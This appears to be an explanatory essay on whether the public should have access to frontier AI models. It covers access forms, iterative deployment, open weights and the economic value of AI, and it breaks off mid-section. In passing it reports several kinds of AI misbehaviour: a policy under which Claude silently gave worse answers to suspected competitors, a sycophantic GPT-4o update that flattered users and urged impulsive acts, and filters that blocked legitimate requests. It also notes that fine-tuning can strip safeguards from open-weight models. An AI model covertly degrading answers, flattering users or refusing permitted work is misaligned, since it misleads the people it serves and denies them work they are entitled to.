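# Should the Public Have Access to the Most Capable AI Models, and Would the Answer Change Near Superhuman Ability?

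## What does it mean to give the public access to a frontier model?

A company must decide who may use a newly trained AI model. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to customers it has checked, sell it to anyone who signs up, or publish it for anyone to download. This is a commercial decision for most software, but for the strongest AI models it is also a safety decision, because a model that can repair a program can often help someone break into one, and because the company cannot always reverse its choice.

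OpenAI began selling access to its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that people on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use it the same day, as could software developers who pay by volume. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous abilities, OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High", one level below, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. It released the model with tighter safeguards on the riskier security requests. OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but scrapped it after it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests.

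A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest ability that any developer has reached at the time. The frontier moves quickly. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Eleven weeks later, its cheaper everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). At that pace, a rule that kept the public from using frontier models would delay access to a given ability by some months rather than deny it permanently.

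### Five forms of access

The forms of access differ mainly in what the developer can still see, change or take back after people start using the model. The list below runs from the most closed to the most open.

In **internal deployment**, only the developer uses the model, for AI research or other work. The developer can log every request, retrain the model or switch it off, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model this way to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which took 11 days, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*.

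Under **vetted access**, the developer or a government approves each user first. The developer still runs the model, so it knows who is asking and can cut off a single customer. Since it has checked the user, it can also block fewer requests. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access through verification programmes.

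**Hosted access with some abilities blocked** lets anyone use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), but the developer runs it and stops certain kinds of request. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. The developer can monitor use, within the privacy terms it has agreed to, and can tighten or loosen the filters without the user doing anything.

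It has reason to do both, because filters also block honest users. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. A block does not always result in a refusal. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to a substitute model, presumably because a safeguard had triggered.

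With **full hosted access**, the developer runs the model and can monitor, change or withdraw it, but ordinary users get every ability available to any outside customer. Clear examples are rare among the most capable models, where Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict security work. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen may come close. TecAdmin lists it with a free tier and mentions no separate version for verified customers, though that is weak evidence about what Google filters.

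With **open weights**, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and alter it. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reported that Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for coding and professional work, on 1 December. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which even at one byte each would fill about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Companies, universities and governments can run a model of this size, and individuals can rent the machines to do so.

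The step from hosting to open weights is the largest of these, for reasons given in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). People can copy and share the file indefinitely, so the developer cannot recall it. They can also strip out the model's safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Some users do this by accident, when harmless-looking changes weaken the safety training and standard tests fail to detect it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has few means of enforcing it. Users in China allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that its licence ruled out. Özcan and colleagues also object to the loose use of "open source" for such releases, because developers often publish the weights but not the training data or code.

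Developers can change who has access to a model much more easily when they host it than when they publish its weights. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model, and opened it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over national security concerns about their cyber abilities. Neither episode could have happened this way with published weights. The same control means users can lose a model they depend on. For example, Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027.

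A company can also offer one model in several forms at once. Amazon sells Ergo as a hosted service and also gives the weights away. The most open form limits how much control the company has, because a customer cut off from the hosted service could carry on with a downloaded copy.

### Three decisions that people tend to merge

People arguing about "releasing" a model often mix up three decisions: whether the model should exist, who may use it, and who may hold its weights.

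A company has to decide whether to build a model before it has anything to release. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The company wants to use the time to better protect its model weights and raise its standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend.

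A promise to keep a model in-house does little to reassure someone who thinks it is too dangerous to build, because the developer would still be using it and a thief could still steal the weights. Wanting ordinary people to share in the benefits of AI is a reason to let them use the model, but letting them download it requires a further argument, which might be about privacy, price, independent research or not having to depend on one company. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason not to publish them but has little bearing on hosted access.

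Different kinds of access are easily confused in the commercial debate over open weights. Supporters in the US technology industry say that open-weight models improve access and competition, while critics cite safety. A cheap hosted model could meet part of the demand for access and competition without the permanent risk that concerns critics, but the host would still decide who gets cut off and what the model refuses.

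### Beneficial compared with what?

Broad access means that anyone may use a model, free or paid, without first passing a check. Whether broad access is beneficial can depend on which of the company's other options it is compared with.

Compared with vetted access, broad access adds the work of people who would not have applied or qualified, such as a student or a small firm with no security staff. It also adds whatever harm is done by people whom the vetting would have kept out. Benefits that vetted access already provides do not count in favour of broad access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers, and that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Once Firefox's makers fix such flaws, everyone who uses the browser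 is safer, whether or not they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

Delaying the release of a model takes less from the public than it may seem, because people keep the models they already have. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and a successor arrived on 17 November. For a few weeks, they went without whatever the cancelled model would have added. The public would lose far more from a long delay, or from one that held back a model much better than anything else on sale. What the public gains from a delay depends on how the developer and others use the time.

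Keeping a model for internal use only is the hardest alternative to judge. The public would still receive some of what the model produced, such as a proof, a medicine or a better product, but the company would choose which problems to use it on. Only the company could use the model to help build the next one.

Harm also has to be measured against a baseline, so the marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. If any one of them had held back, it would have removed less risk, and less benefit, than if it had been the only company launching one. This does not settle what the three should do together.

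### Superhuman and superintelligent

The rest of the question concerns much stronger systems. A system is superhuman in a field if it does better than the best people in that field. Chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades but can do nothing else. A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual field, from mathematics to persuasion and strategy.

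Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence. Definitions vary, but AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Even if he is right, that would not make Astra superintelligent.

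Results on a single test are even narrower. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a statement from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system finds its way in unfamiliar environments. Kamradt described this as human-level performance on that benchmark. The result is good evidence that the model can learn in small puzzle worlds, but much weaker evidence that it could run a laboratory.

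A developer whose model is dangerous in one or two fields can try to block those fields and sell access to the rest, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. If a system were far ahead of people at nearly everything, it is much less clear which fields would be harmless.

### What anyone can use in December 2026

The table gives the highest Artificial Analysis index scores that Mynavi News reported after the November launches, with each model at its strongest setting. Prices are per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process and generate. A million tokens is roughly 1,500 printed pages.

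| Model | Developer | Index score | Price, input / output | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | $8 / $40 | All paid Claude plans; API |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | $8 / $40 | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans; API |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | $4 / $20 | API |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | $2 / $10 | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans; API |

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, belongs in the same group. It led the index with a score of 58 on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current generation of tests. All of these models are hosted, and their developers do not publish the weights.

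Broad access at this level means access for people who can pay. Long, difficult jobs use many tokens, and Artificial Analysis spent an average of $26.54 per task running Fable 5.2 through the index, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is much less than a day of expert labour costs in a rich country, but it is expensive for a student in a poor country.

Models that people can download are some way behind the best closed ones. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues described open-weight models as rapidly closing the gap. On the October 2026 index, the best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 against the leader's 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had not yet released the weights, scored 46. When Artificial Analysis included models with promised weights, it found a gap of 12 points on the new index and only 3 on the previous edition,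 so the size of the gap may depend heavily on the choice of tests. Ergo came out too late for that ranking.

Outsiders know much less about any models more capable than the public ones. The clearest cases are those that vetted customers can use. Mythos 5.2 can do security and biology work that Fable 5.2 blocks, and PYMNTS describes GPT-6 Cyber as OpenAI's most capable security model. Both are stronger in particular fields, but that does not make them stronger overall. Companies also have models that no outsider can use, though these are not necessarily better. Anthropic says that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents working in parallel finished the Fermat proof in 30 hours, while the company's unreleased model had needed 11 days in the earlier attempt.

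## Why might broad access be good for society?

People who favour broad access usually give one or more of four reasons: developers learn from seeing a model in use, wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, it lets outsiders check the model, and leaving people out is unfair. These reasons do not all support the same policy. Learning from use works best with a hosted model, which the developer can correct, while concern about power leads many people to ask for open weights.

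### Learning by release

OpenAI is the best-known defender of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each model in turn so that the developer and society can learn from it before the next one arrives. OpenAI made the case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and returned to it in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot foresee all of a model's faults and misuses through theory and in-house testing.
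2. Real use brings many of them to light.
3. Mistakes with today's models cost less than mistakes with later, stronger ones.
4. People and institutions adapt better to a series of small changes than to one large change.
5. So a developer should release its models as it builds them, and use what it learns to make the next one safer.

OpenAI's experience supports the second premise. When it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, its staff worried most about political disinformation, and they capped the length of the text the model could produce. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, including people promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Neither use had featured prominently in its risk assessments. The length caps made little difference to the number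 of violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

A second case is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had done well in automated tests, and a small group of trial users had seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured excessive agreement. Staff saw the problem within two days of the full release and began restoring the old version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

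The GPT-4o case is weaker evidence for the first premise. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its test results looked good. If it had listened to them, it might have caught the fault without involving the public.

GPT-3 started as a private beta, and OpenAI kept a waiting list until shortly before it published those lessons. Much of what it learned therefore came from users it had let in gradually, so the case doesn't show that everyone needs access. A large public mainly adds variety in how people use a model. In 2025, for example, OpenAI noticed how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. It would probably not have learned this from a selected group of software firms.

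### GPT-2 and the dispute over caution

The longest-running argument about release concerns GPT-2, a model that now looks weak. It could write a page of coherent prose, but it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company released a version about one-twelfth the size, called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

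Many researchers objected. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. But withholding the model could delay access by months at most, because others were already replicating it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown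 University, records that the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced a replication and said he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only partly reassuring, because anyone could download the smaller versions and run them privately, leaving OpenAI with no usage logs to search. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

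In 2025 OpenAI described this episode as an example of "outsized caution". It explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer who expects this has to treat today's weak systems as practice for AGI and handle them more carefully than their abilities warrant. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one.

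Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this account, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said the company had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing it in steps and sharing lessons at each one, and that none of its caution had rested on expecting a sudden jump. He was more concerned about the burden of proof, because he thought the new account treated warnings as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

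The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the motive, since it discusses fake news, spam and abusive text and does not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since come to agree with Brundage in part. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that in his 2026 statement of principles, he still considered the fears overblown in hindsight but credited the episode with leading to iterative deployment.

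The harmless outcome does not settle whether the caution was excessive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew in 2019 what the effect would be, and that the purpose of releasing gradually is to find out while the developer can still stop. OpenAI could not recall the versions it had published, so it could only have stopped before releasing the next size up, but checking was still worth a nine-month delay.

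### Does the argument support moving fast?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised a different objection in 2023. He accepted that gradual change is better than sudden change, but argued that a developer who believed this would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 a few months later. Alexander concluded that the argument for gradual change counts against building models in secret and releasing them all at once, but does not support developing them as fast as possible.

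*OpenAI just changed its principals* (Euronews, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2026 principles, which call on society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability, understand it, integrate it". But only eleven weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is hardly enough time for a legislature or a school system to notice a new level of ability, let alone integrate it.

OpenAI could answer that frequent releases keep each step small. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, though he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Smaller steps also do not give institutions more time to adapt. They have one year to adapt to a year's improvement, whether it reaches them in two releases or twelve, and only slower development would give them longer.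 Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next models is therefore closer to what Alexander proposed than delaying the release of a finished model would be.

Alexander also tried to reconstruct better arguments for moving fast. A careful developer with a lead over its rivals might save that lead for the dangerous period, when it could pause to let researchers study the models that matter most. Fast progress now might use up the easy improvements in software, so later progress would depend on building huge computers, which is slow and hard to hide. An early scare might also push governments to act while there is still time.

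He was sceptical of all three. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so the lead might be gone by the time someone wanted to use it. The alignment researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. The plan also required companies and governments to behave much better in the future than they did at the time. He looks right so far on the first point, since the flagship launches of November 2026 followed one another closely.

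Another reason, given by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is that people will need strong AI to defend themselves against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. If he is right, defenders need strong models soon, but the general public may not, because a company could give defenders vetted access.

### Mistakes small enough to correct

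Learning by release also depends on people being able to notice a mistake and repair it before it does lasting damage, a condition that OpenAI's argument only implies. The GPT-4o update mostly met this condition because OpenAI noticed the fault and withdrew the update within days, though that may have been too late for someone who had acted on bad advice. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's published weights, but that release met the condition because the model was too weak to do much harm. A model that taught someone how to make a dangerous pathogen would not meet it even if the developer hosted the model, because closing the user's account would not erase what the user had learned.

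In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. In 2025, it added that it might one day limit a model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed.

It is hard to know when that day has come. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, but only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. He expects that stronger models may defeat existing safety methods at about the same time as they make a failure more dangerous. If so, a long run of harmless releases would be little evidence that releasing such a model is safe. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that a gradual rollout can still expose the world to a harmful ability before the developer has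 dealt with it.

The argument is therefore strong for faults of tone, bias and reliability, which many users will notice and a developer can fix, but weak for any ability that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 roughly follow this distinction.

### Spreading power

Ben Brooks makes a different case for access in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). His argument can be put this way:

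1. If work and public services come to depend on frontier models, whoever controls the models gains power over everyone who needs them.
2. When developers keep the weights to themselves, a handful of companies hold that control, and users cannot properly inspect or adapt what they depend on.
3. The evidence that open models add to catastrophic risk is too uncertain to justify this.
4. So frontier models should normally be open, and governments should restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk they cannot reduce more cheaply.

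Brooks calls the alternative "digital feudalism", an economy in which workers, small firms and public agencies rent their essential tools from a few owners. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski shares this worry in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously but objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. He cites an Anthropic policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, and objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

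OpenAI uses the same language to defend its hosted products, and its public policy agenda promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (OpenAI, 2026). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had already given the main reply in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that an AI company's staff can study the full model, retrain it and use it without filters, while customers get a narrow service that the company controls. On this view, selling subscriptions to everyone would not remove the most important inequality, which is between the company and its customers.

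People can benefit from using a hosted model even though, as Howard rightly says, the company keeps control of it. A two-person law firm that can rent Fable 5.2 can compete better with a large firm. If Anthropic treats it badly, it can switch to OpenAI or Google, which sell models of similar strength. Switching would not help if all the hosts adopted the same rule or the US government imposed one on them. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises this worry about the government's intervention in the release of GPT-5.6, suggesting that a state with authoritarian leanings might want to shape how models describe the world.

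Open weights remove much of this dependence. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Users can also adapt open models. Brooks counted more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can fine-tune open models for languages that commercial developers neglect, and use them where internet connections are poor.

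The same framework sets out the drawbacks of open models, even though one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, develops them. The developer cannot recall the weights, protect the safeguards or see who is misusing the model. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a repaired version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove markers that identify text or images as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for an open model than for a hosted one.

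Brooks's third premise, written in August 2025, was that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. It has held up worse than his other premises. GPT-6.2 Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating measures ability rather than actual harm, but it makes "negligible" hard to defend for cyberattacks.

Open weights also do not end dependence on large companies. As Brooks concedes, frontier models cost so much that only a few firms may be able to train them, and those firms may share them only for a time. Meta long championed open models, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future models closed. If a company stopped releasing its models, people would still have the copies they had downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer models.

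Howard responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that most people would use powerful models to create and to protect. This argument is strongest where many defenders can pool their efforts, as they do when finding and repairing flaws in shared software. It is weaker for biology, where a single attacker might do enormous damage and defence is slow. The concern about power is a good reason to publish weights when a model's dangerous abilities add little to what people already have. For more dangerous models, it better supports competition between hosts, limits on their discretion, and something like Konwinski's proposed "research commons", which would use public and philanthropic money to give independent researchers computing power and access to frontier models.

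### Checking the developer's claims

One reason for broad access is that it lets outsiders test companies' claims about what their models can do and how safe they are. Companies have a commercial interest in concluding that their models are ready to sell. Researchers, journalists and ordinary users have different interests and expertise, but they can only test models they can use.

Vetted researchers can find some of a model's problems before the public gets access to it. In 2019 OpenAI shared the unreleased GPT-2 with four research organisations. A team at Cornell University studied whether readers believed its writing. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda.

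For some research questions, vetted access is better than public access to a hosted model. Tse and colleagues note that researchers who want to trace how a model reaches its answers often need its weights, which paying customers never see. A company could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

But the four partners studied dangers that OpenAI already had in mind: disinformation, extremism, bias and the difficulty of detecting machine-written text. That list did not include the medical spam that later appeared on GPT-3. Users find problems that nobody thought to study, and journalists can follow up complaints that a company would rather not discuss. A company that chooses its own examiners can also decline to renew their access.

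AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) estimates that limited outside access misses most of the benefits of public release, because the public also needs to see for itself what AI can do. The blog presents this estimate as a guess, and it is hard to test. The estimate seems more plausible for public awareness than for technical research, where a few well-equipped teams can do a lot.

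Public access to a hosted model is an imperfect check, because outsiders depend on the company to give them the model it claims to be selling. Under the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised, a researcher whose experiment resembled competitive training might have been given worse answers and measured those without knowing it. Relying on users to find faults also raises a moral objection, since they may be harmed in the process. Chaudhry called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Outside testing before release would answer part of that complaint, and users could still find faults the testers missed.

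### Fairness and access by invitation

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". Giving access by invitation tends to work against this. A company that quickly needs a short list of trustworthy users will turn to organisations it already knows, which are likely to be large, well connected and based nearby. Any advantage these organisations gain over their competitors would be partly due to whom they knew.

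The first outside users of GPT-5.6 were a small group of enterprise customers. A start-up, a university or a foreign ministry could have had equally good uses for it. According to AI Futures Notes, the US government restricted Claude Fable through export controls. Export controls exist to limit what reaches foreign users.

Firms and governments outside the United States have the most reason to object to restricted access. They too run banks, hospitals and power grids that need protection from attackers using AI. They benefit when an approved American customer fixes a flaw in a web browser they also use, but that customer is unlikely to check software that a foreign tax office wrote for itself. The tax office has to wait for access, ask an approved firm for help or rely on weaker models, and the people it serves can't vote in the United States, whose government sets the terms.

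Broad access removes the need for an invitation but leaves other barriers. After OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API, individuals could still sign up only in supported countries and territories. Users also have to pay. Open weights help people whom a hosting provider will not serve, if they can get the hardware to run the model.

The fairness argument is stronger against secret or arbitrary selection than against vetting itself. A company could publish its criteria, accept applicants from any country, give reasons for refusals and subsidise those who cannot pay. This would not satisfy someone who thinks everybody has an equal claim to the technology, but it would answer the complaint that access depends on connections. Fairness can also support restricting access, because people who never use a model can still suffer from what others do with it, and many of them live in countries that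 had no say in its release.

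## What has the public gained, and does it need the strongest model for that?

There is now fairly good evidence that people value AI tools, but nearly all of it compares having AI with having none. A company deciding whether to hold back its newest model needs to compare that model with the one its customers already use, because people could gain a great deal from AI and still lose little by waiting for the next version.

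### How many people use it

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users (新浪网, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). It had 100 million in November 2023 and about 700 million in July 2025 (IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026).

Most of these people do not pay. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) put the number of paying users in December at just over 100 million, or about one in twelve, including the seats companies buy for their staff. OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on paid plans, so most ChatGPT users were benefiting from weaker models.

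Relatively few people use the products built for long, difficult jobs, where a stronger model should help most. Sina (新浪网) reports that ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, together have 35 million weekly users. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's total.

### What people would accept to give it up

Economists try to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They do this because the number of users doesn't measure how much those users benefit, and neither does the price when most of them pay nothing. One way to estimate it is to ask people how much money they would need to receive to go without the product for a while.

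Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this with two samples of American adults, about 1,500 in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a specific payment, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Participants therefore didn't have to name a price themselves, which people find hard to do.

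The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, showing what share of users would keep their AI tools at each amount. The median value is the amount at which half would accept. The mean is the area under the curve, which they cut off at $500. To get a national total, they multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
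|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The mean is more than ten times the median, so a minority of users account for most of the total. Half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for less than $12, while 12% of respondents refused $500. If 12% of all users value the tools at $500 or more, they account for at least $60 of the $124.50 mean. A higher cap would have produced a larger total, so the $172 billion is best treated as a rough estimate.

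The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody lost access. And the method can count some harms as benefits. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot, or can no longer do a task without it, will demand more money to give it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out effects such as digital addiction and loss of expertise. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 might have scored well on a survey like this.

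The comparison with revenue has probably changed too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their total with a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, and concluded that users keep most of the value. Mediasat reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter and that OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter. Those sums include business customers and other countries, so they cannot be compared directly with the American surplus, but companies are clearly collecting much more than they were.

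### More code, but little sign of more use

The largest studies of what people produce with AI cover software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

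Developers who had adopted all three kinds of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install). More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but it isn't clear from the data which.

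Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simple production model with that elasticity, if AI makes a share *s* of the work free and instant while people do the rest as before, output can rise at most by a factor of

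(1 − *s*)^(−1/3)

If writing code is half of the cost of software, even a perfect code-writing model would raise output by only about 26%. To raise output much more, a model would have to take over other stages as well. So a small improvement at a task AI already does well may add very little, while the first model that people can trust to review code could add a lot.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found the same bottleneck in one company's records. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of the proposals, down from 89%, and AI reviewed many of the rest. The company therefore kept up partly by having people check a smaller share of its code, and a count of finished work would not show whether faults were accumulating.

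Early results for expert programmers were worse. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, had found that tools from the first half of 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a new trial with later tools in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that the new results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit. The refusals suggest that these developers found the tools useful, though they may also have come to depend on them.

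The gains look much smaller across all programmers than among people who adopt every tool. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of such studies, thought by March 2026 that an effect was starting to appear in national productivity statistics.

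Software is a poor guide to people's other uses of AI. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83% of users looked for information and 55% sought practical guidance. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a US Senate committee that researchers had also studied AI in customer support, law, writing and education. For a student or a patient, speed is a weak measure of benefit. A student who finishes an essay sooner may have learned less, and a quick answer about a symptom helps only if it is right and the person acts on it sensibly.

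### How much does a newer model add?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks using one of 13 language models. Participants were randomly assigned models trained with different amounts of computing power, according to *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary of the experiment. The results can therefore be used to compare newer models with older ones, rather than AI with no AI.

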